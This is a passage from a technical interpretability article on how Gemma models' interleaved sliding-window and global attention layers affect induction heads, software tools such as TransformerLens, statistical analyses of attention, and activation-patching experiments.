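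The evidence from Gemma fits this. The known induction heads of Gemma 2 2B are split between local and global layers, while the top heads on Neuronpedia's list for Gemma 3 12B are all global. But the models also differ in size, training length and share of global layers, and the scoring method may favour global heads, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the window.

None of the training studies looked at individual heads. Cabannes and colleagues' models with alternating local and global layers would suit such a study because they differ mainly in the window. An experimenter could score their induction heads only on repeats less than 128 tokens apart, which every layer in every model can attend to. If the proposed mechanism is right, the strongest induction heads should move from global to local layers as the training window grows.

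Switching off the global layers' long-range attention would test the same idea at greater distances. In a model trained with a fixed window of 2,048, this should hardly affect recall from 1,000 tokens back, since the local heads would have learned to handle it. In a model with a window of 128, recall at that distance should drop sharply. A model trained with random windows would be the most interesting case, because training would have encouraged both its local and global heads to learn the same lookup, so either might compensate for losing the other.

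## How must analysis tools and experiments handle layers that differ?

An experiment can show which layers hold a circuit only if the software runs each layer as it was trained. Mistakes are easy to miss because a program that runs one of Gemma 2's local layers with a global mask gives no error message, and its output is exactly right on any text shorter than the window.

### How TransformerLens builds each layer

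Many researchers use TransformerLens, an open-source library, to read and change a model's internal states while it runs. Its *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) shows the library's attention code and marks which lines ran during a test in May 2026.

The code gives every layer its own mask, a square table with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. It starts with the causal mask and, if the layer is local, clears every entry more than W − 1 places to the left of the diagonal.

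The table's width and height both equal the maximum text length the user sets. At Gemma 3's full 131,072 tokens and one byte per entry, it would take about 17 gigabytes in every layer, which is a good reason to load the model with a shorter maximum. TransformerLens also keeps all past keys and values while generating text and uses the mask to hide the old ones, so its local layers don't save cache memory.

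For the position encoding, the code uses the local RoPE base if the layer is local and the configuration contains one. Otherwise it uses the model's main base. In Gemma 3, local layers should therefore get a base of 10,000 and global layers a base of 1,000,000. In Gemma 3 4B, the code also slows the rotation by a factor of 8, but only in the global layers.

Local layers get the wrong rotary base when a text is longer than the maximum the user set. The code then builds a longer rotation table, but it uses the main base for every layer. Gemma 3's local layers would switch from a base of 10,000 to 1,000,000, and the middle rotary pair of a 256-dimensional head would turn ten times too slowly. The new table replaces the old one for all positions and stays in memory, so later, shorter texts in the same session would get the wrong base too. This comes from reading the code, and a run on a long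 text could confirm it.

The May test run couldn't have caught the problem because none of its texts were long enough to trigger the extension. It built local masks, but it never ran the line that selects the local base or the line that slows the rotation in global layers.

TransformerLens can also wrap Hugging Face's version of a model instead of rebuilding it, and its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3 module* documents the adapter that does this for Gemma 3. When the developers test the adapter's components separately, all attention layers have to share one position encoding. They chose the local one because about 85% of the layers use it. The global layers (5, 11, 17 and 23) therefore get the wrong encoding in these tests, which the developers call "an acceptable tradeoff".

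The documentation describes this substitution only for component tests, so it doesn't show that the wrapped model runs incorrectly in normal use. But a test that uses the substitution would miss any mistake in how the global layers rotate their queries and keys. The list of four global layers also fits only the smallest Gemma 3 models, since the 4B model has a fifth, layer 29.

A better test is to compare the whole model's output with that of a trusted implementation on text longer than both the window and the maximum length set at loading. A 50-token prompt would test neither the local mask nor the extended rotation table.

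### Which layers of Gemma 2 are local?

In 2024, shortly after Google released Gemma 2, the Hugging Face user dzhulgakov reported in *Can't repro MMLU* that the model scored far too low on the MMLU exam, with 58% for the base model and 69% for the instruction-tuned one. The model's internal values first differed from another implementation's at the sliding-window layers. Turning off the sliding window brought the score back to 71%, though it is unclear from the post which of the two models this was.

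The code in that report applied the sliding window to odd-numbered layers, counting from 0, but Google's own code applies it to even-numbered ones. In MaxText, Google's open-source library for training models, each Gemma 2 block runs a local layer and then a global one, so layers 0, 2, 4 and so on are local. Hugging Face's later code in *modular gemma2* has the same order, so the early version had the two kinds of layer reversed.

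However, the low score must have come from a fault in the sliding-window code other than the reversed order. As dzhulgakov noted, MMLU prompts are shorter than the 4,096-token window, and on such prompts Gemma 2's two kinds of layer work identically when the code is correct.

Nobody in the discussion identified that fault. When another user asked about version 4.42.3 of Hugging Face's library, dzhulgakov replied that the report was older than that version and that the model now worked. The release note, *Make sure we have attention softcapping for "eager" GEMMA2 model*, describes restoring a limit on attention scores that matters most for the 27B model. It doesn't mention layer order. The missing limit is also a poor explanation for the 58%, because turning off the window raised the score without restoring the limit.

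On prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, the reversed order would have seriously hurt performance, because the layers trained as global would have lost access to everything beyond the window and the layers trained as local would have received thousands of keys they had never had to ignore. This problem doesn't show up in an MMLU score, so a developer who fixed the other fault and got 71% could have kept the wrong order without noticing.

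Traces of both conventions remain in Zare Chavoshi's port of Gemma 2 to another programming framework, *Source code for easydel.__init__.modules.gemma2.modeling_gemma2_flax*. The attention code gives the sliding window to even layers, but a flag called "is_sliding" in the same file is true for odd layers. Nothing in the file uses the flag, so the model runs correctly, but an experimenter who sorted layers by it would get every label wrong.

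The Hugging Face discussion *Sliding window vs. Global Attention* quotes a warning from vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, that Gemma 2 uses a sliding window in "every odd layer". This is correct when counting layers from 1 but not from 0. That version of vLLM could not run the window, so it made every layer global and limited texts to 4,096 tokens. Long-context results for Gemma 2 from that version therefore can't show any effect of the window.

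The attention code in TransformerLens runs each layer as local or global according to the model's configuration. Anyone studying Gemma 2 with the library should therefore print the type of layer 0. If it is "global", the configuration follows the early Hugging Face order, which needs to be reversed.

As a further check, changing a token exactly 4,096 positions before a query should leave layer 0's output at the query unchanged. The order of local and global layers also matters for published results. If it were reversed, all four of Gemma-2-2B's known induction heads would switch between local and global, and the strongest, L15H0, would become local.

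### Averages over two kinds of head

Even when the software is right, an average over all heads can mislead. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of why models lose facts in long texts. The theory assumes that attention scores on irrelevant sentences behave like independent random noise from a single bell curve. Ghaffari and colleagues tested this assumption on Gemma 3 4B by hiding a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 other sentences and asking for the code.

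The model has 272 heads, 8 in each of its 34 layers. For each head, the researchers added up the final token's attention on each irrelevant sentence and took the logarithm of each sum. They then pooled the values from all heads and from ten prompts of each length.

Gemma's average attention was highest near the start and end of the text with 20 and 50 sentences, but with 100 sentences the profile had a sharp step. Llama 3 8B, where every layer is global, had a smooth profile at all three lengths. Ghaffari and colleagues consider the step consistent with Gemma's mix of sliding-window and global layers, but they warn that the two models also differ in size, training and tokenization.

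The text lengths support their explanation. In a related test, 400 sentences came to about 5,400 tokens, or 13.5 tokens each. At that rate, the texts with 20 and 50 sentences were about 270 and 675 tokens long, well within the 1,024-token window, but those with 100 sentences were about 1,350 tokens long. Roughly their first 24 sentences were outside the window, so the 232 local heads gave them zero attention and only the 40 global heads could attend to them. If both kinds of head gave a sentence equal attention whenever they could, the average over all heads would drop to 15% of its former level at the edge of the window.

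The zeros also affect the statistics. At 100 sentences, they make up about a fifth of all the pooled values (85% of the heads times 24% of the sentences). Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, an analysis has to drop these values or replace them with a small number, and either choice changes the distribution it tests. The check for independence between neighbouring sentences also gave its most extreme result at 100 sentences, where the p-value was below 10⁻⁹⁹, compared with 0.32 at 50 sentences.

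The mask doesn't explain why excess kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur, rose from 2.7 to 6.6 in Gemma between 20 and 50 sentences, because all the sentences were still inside the window. In Llama it fell from 2.3 to 1.0 over the same range. Local and global layers in Gemma 3 differ on texts of any length because they use different RoPE bases and learned different functions in training, so pooling their heads may mix two distributions even on a short text. Analysing the 232 local heads and the 40 global heads separately would show how much of each effect comes from the mixture. The step should then appear only among the local heads.

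Attention entropy has a similar problem. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n. In Gemma 3, this is at most 6.9 for a local head but 8.5 for a global head at position 5,000. Ranking all heads by entropy on long texts would therefore partly rank them by layer type. Dividing each head's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens it can attend to puts local and global heads on the same scale.

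### Random heads are not always a fair control

To test whether certain heads matter, researchers usually switch them off and compare the damage with that from switching off the same number of random heads. In an interleaved model, the random heads need to come from the same kind of layer as the tested heads. Only 40 of Gemma 3 4B's 272 heads are global, so 38% of random sets of six heads contain no global head. If the tested heads are six global heads that read a distant fact, switching off a set with no global head could hardly hurt the answer. The tested heads would then look special even if switching off any six global heads did the same damage.

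Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, studied how vision-language models decide which of two pictures matches a pair of examples. The model can match by the objects shown or by an abstract pattern, such as small, large, small. They made two versions of each prompt for Gemma 4 26B, with the answer options swapped. They then copied each head's output at the final position from one version into the other, one head at a time.

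Most heads had almost no effect. The two clear exceptions were L28H12, which supported the abstract match, and L12H11, which supported the object match. The researchers then switched off the three heads that most supported the abstract match and tested the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Accuracy fell more than when they switched off three random heads.

Minegishi and colleagues don't say whether the random heads came from the same kind of layer as the selected ones. Layer 28 is local if the model follows the pattern in MaxText, which repeats five local layers and then one global, and the count starts at 0. If every layer has the same number of heads, about 42% of random sets of three would include at least one global head, and removing it might do a different kind of damage. Drawing the random heads only from local layers, or from the same layers as the selected heads, would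 remove this doubt.

If the researchers count layers from 1, L12 is layer 11 in zero-based numbering, which is global, while L28 is still local. The head in L12 could then compare pictures at any distance, which a local head could not.

The prompts also seem to be about as long as the sliding window. Each contains four images and a short instruction. At Gemma 4's setting of up to 280 tokens per image, an image can take up about 261 tokens, so four would need 1,044, slightly more than the 1,024 that a local layer can attend to. At a larger image setting, a local head at the final position couldn't attend to the first image at all.

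Most other tests of this kind use texts of a few dozen tokens, which are too short for the sliding-window mask to block anything. The two tokens that the test is about must be at least W positions apart, so a text longer than W is not enough. For example, a 3,000-token prompt does not test the window if the question comes right after the relevant sentence.

Heads can also differ in size. One published configuration file in the format of Google's Gemma 4 sets the head size to 256 numbers, or 512 in global layers. The TransformerLens attention code reads one head count and one head size from the configuration and uses them for every layer, so it would need changes for such a model. Experimenters' own scripts often make the same assumption when they store results in a single table indexed by layer, head and position in the head's vector. Comparing the raw lengths of query or key vectors between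 the two kinds of head would also be misleading, since a vector with 512 numbers tends to be longer than one with 256.

### A worked test: direct read or relay?

Suppose Gemma 3 4B correctly answers a question about a fact 5,000 tokens back. A global head may have read the fact from its source, or other tokens may have carried it forward. At that distance, telling the two routes apart takes interventions, because the depth at which the fact arrives isn't enough. Five local steps can cover 5,115 tokens (5 × 1,023), so layers 0 to 4 could in principle finish a relay before the first global layer runs.

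The experimenter writes two prompts that differ in one token. One contains "The password for the archive is copper", and the other has "silver" instead of "copper". Both continue with the same neutral filler and end with a question about the password, so that the next token is the answer. The password is 5,000 positions before the final token, and a few hundred tokens of other text come before it to keep it away from the attention sink at the start.

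Gemma 3 4B should manage this task. Ghaffari and colleagues found that it gave the right code every time in texts of up to about 5,400 tokens with neutral filler. The filler must not contain similar sentences, though. Among 50 irrelevant sentences, one decoy with the same wording but a different number lowered accuracy to 67%, and two lowered it to 33%.

The model should also answer without reasoning first. When Minegishi and colleagues switched off the three strongest abstract-matching heads in Gemma 4 26B, its accuracy fell to chance when it answered directly, but it still scored 100% when it wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning gives the model extra routes to the answer, which would hide the effect of an intervention.

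**The measure.** Let Δ be the model's score for "copper" minus its score for "silver" at the final token. It should be positive for the copper text and negative for the silver text. When the experimenter copies internal states from the copper run into the silver run, the recovery is

$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{silver}}}{\Delta_{\text{copper}} - \Delta_{\text{silver}}}.$$

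A recovery of 0 means the copied states changed nothing, and a recovery of 1 means they made the model answer as if it had read the copper text.

Before intervening, the experimenter can check the software by comparing the internal states of the two runs position by position. The texts differ only in the password token, so a difference at any other position shows that information about the password has reached it. After layer 0, only the password token and the 1,023 tokens after it can differ. Each further local layer extends this limit by 1,023 tokens, to 2,046 after layer 1. A difference beyond the limit before layer 5 means the software is running a local layer as global.

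Geva and colleagues introduced *attention knockout* in 2023 to trace how models recall facts. It blocks attention from chosen queries to chosen keys in chosen layers, and the experimenter measures how much the prediction changes. Local layers in Gemma 3 already can't attend across 5,000 tokens, so only the global layers (5, 11, 17, 23 and 29) need a cut. Each cut in the table includes the ones above it, and the experimenter applies them in order until the model no longer answers "copper" in the copper run.

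| Cut in the five global layers | If the answer fails at this point |
|---|---|
| The final token cannot attend to the password sentence | The final token read the password directly |
| No token in the question can attend to it | An earlier question token read it, and later layers moved it to the end |
| No later token at all can attend to it | Filler tokens picked it up through a global layer and passed it on |
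| Each token can attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens and the very first one | Local heads moved it to tokens near its source, and global heads read it there |

If the model still answers correctly after all four cuts, it can pass the password along using only local steps. The last cut leaves the first token visible because global heads may use it as a sink, and that token can't carry the password.

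In TransformerLens, an experimenter can change attention scores between the mask and the softmax. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the softmax divide the head's weight among the remaining tokens. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights as they were, so the head writes less in total. The first method may do damage of its own, as removing an attention sink does.

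A control can show how much of the effect comes from such side effects. For the first three cuts, the experimenter instead blocks a filler sentence of the same length near the password. The control must also use the global layers, because blocking a 5,000-token connection in a local layer changes nothing. If the experimenter picked layers at random from all 34, 85% of the control cuts would have no effect. For the last cut, which restricts every layer, the experimenter can move the password to within 1,000 tokens of the question to test whether the model still works at all.

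**Patching the source.** The cuts show which connections the model needs, but not at which layer the password leaves its source. To find the layer, the experimenter runs the silver text and replaces the state at the password token with the copper run's state, at the input to one layer at a time. This takes 34 runs per pair of texts. Recovery must be 1 at the input to layer 0, because replacing the state there is the same as changing the word.

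If a global head in layer 17 reads the password directly, recovery should stay near 1 up to the input to layer 17 and drop at the input to layer 18. If several global layers read it, recovery should drop after each of them. A decline across layers 6 to 10, which are all local, would mean that the password has moved to neighbouring tokens and that the model reads it from there. At the inputs to layers 30 to 33, recovery must be exactly 0, because the remaining layers are all local and together cover at most 4,092 positions. Any other value indicates a mistake in the mask or the positions.

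Even when recovery is low in the upper layers, the answer token may still use the source there. Copies of the information elsewhere in the text may outweigh the state that the experimenter changed, as probably happened in Shan and colleagues' counting test.

**Patching the tokens in between.** The last step tests the filler tokens themselves, in both directions:

- The experimenter runs the copper text but replaces the states of all the filler tokens between the password and the question with those from the silver run, at the input to one layer. If the model still answers "copper", it doesn't need a relay through the filler from that layer on.
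- The experimenter runs the silver text and copies in the copper run's filler states. If the model now answers "copper", the filler holds the password in a form that the model uses.

In the second experiment, the source still contains "silver", so a head may read it directly, and that information may compete with the copied states. Blocking attention to the password sentence in the global layers, as in the third cut, removes most of this competition.

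If the filler matters, the experimenter can repeat the test on blocks of about 250 tokens to find which positions carry the password information at each depth. Testing twenty blocks at the inputs to five layers takes 100 runs. At the input to layer 2, blocks more than 2,046 tokens past the password must have no effect, because information about the password can't have reached them. If no single block has much effect, the information probably took parallel paths, and the experimenter should go back to larger blocks.

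**Reading the results together.** The combinations point to different routes:

| Route | Cuts | Patching the source | Patching the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct read at the final token | Fails at the first cut | Drops after a global layer | No effect |
| Read by a question token | Fails at the second cut | Drops after a global layer | No effect |
| Local steps, then a global read | Fails at the fourth cut | Declines across local layers | Strong effect near the password |
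| Local relay alone | Survives all cuts | Declines early | Strong effect, farther along at each layer |

Real results may not match just one row. If a model uses two routes at once, cutting one may leave the answer intact. That shows only that another route can take over, so patching the filler in the uncut copper run is the better guide to what the model normally does. If the answer survives every cut and no patch has any effect, the interventions probably never changed the model's computation. The wording of a single pair of texts may also favour one route, so the experimenter should repeat the procedure with different passwords, fillers and questions.

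Recording the full attention maps of all 272 heads for a text of 5,200 tokens would take about 15 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. The memory needed grows with the square of the text length, which is why Ghaffari and colleagues stopped their attention analysis at 100 sentences. Saving only the rows for the question tokens reduces the 15 gigabytes to a few dozen megabytes.

In Gemma 4 E4B, which reuses keys and values, a drop in recovery after the input to layer 23 comes from the architecture and isn't evidence of a read.

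### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Another way to trace a prediction is to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. Anthropic researchers introduced this method, called circuit tracing, in 2025. It replaces the feed-forward networks with *transcoders*, trained substitutes that represent each network's computation with many features, only a few of which are active at any token. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of transcoders and related tools for Gemma 3. Neuronpedia lists it for the 12B model under *12-gemmascope-2-res-16k*.

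The method runs the model once, records all the attention weights and then treats them as constants. With the weights fixed, an attention head is just a linear map from the source token to the query token. If feature f is active with strength z_f at position s, its contribution through one head to a feature g at position q is

$$c = z_f \, a_{qs} \, (e_g^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_f),$$

where a_qs is the recorded attention weight, d_f is the vector that f writes, W_OV is the head's copying matrix, and e_g is the direction that g reads. (The formula leaves out the normalisation factors, which the method also holds fixed.) An edge in the graph adds up the contributions of all such paths between the two features.

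Local and global layers need no separate treatment in this calculation, because a local head's weight a_qs, and therefore its contribution, is zero when s is outside the window. The layer schedule still limits which edges can exist. In Gemma 3 4B, a feature in layer 6 at the password can't have an edge to a feature in layer 10 at a token 5,000 positions later, because layers 7 to 10 are all local and cover at most 4,092 positions. It can have an edge to a feature in layer 11, which is global. If an edge appears where the schedule rules it out, the program recorded its attention weights with the wrong mask.

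One edge can still combine several routes. Suppose the graph connects the password to a feature in layer 20 at the final token. A global head in layer 11 or 17 may have read the password directly, or a local head may have moved it to the full stop, where a global head read it. If no transcoder feature at the full stop is involved, the graph adds both routes into the same edge and doesn't show that one passed through the full stop. To separate them, an experimenter can set the recorded attention weights from the final token to the password to zero in the global layers and compute the edge again. Whatever remains came through other tokens.

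Fixed attention also leaves out the step that matters most for retrieval, in which a head selects the sentence containing "copper" from 5,000 tokens. That selection depends on the queries and keys, and the method takes its result as given. The graph can trace how "copper" travelled to the final token once a head was attending to it, but it can't predict what would happen if a decoy sentence appeared, because the decoy would change the attention weights.

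Luger and colleagues' tool for breaking down attention scores can fill part of this gap. An experimenter could use the attribution graph to find which global head carried the password, then use the score breakdown to see which features made that head attend to the password. Here, the word "archive" in the question should match information that earlier layers wrote at the password's position, much as an induction head matches a token to information written by a previous-token head. The breakdown covers one head and one pair of tokens at a time, so a relay of several steps would need a separate analysis for each step.
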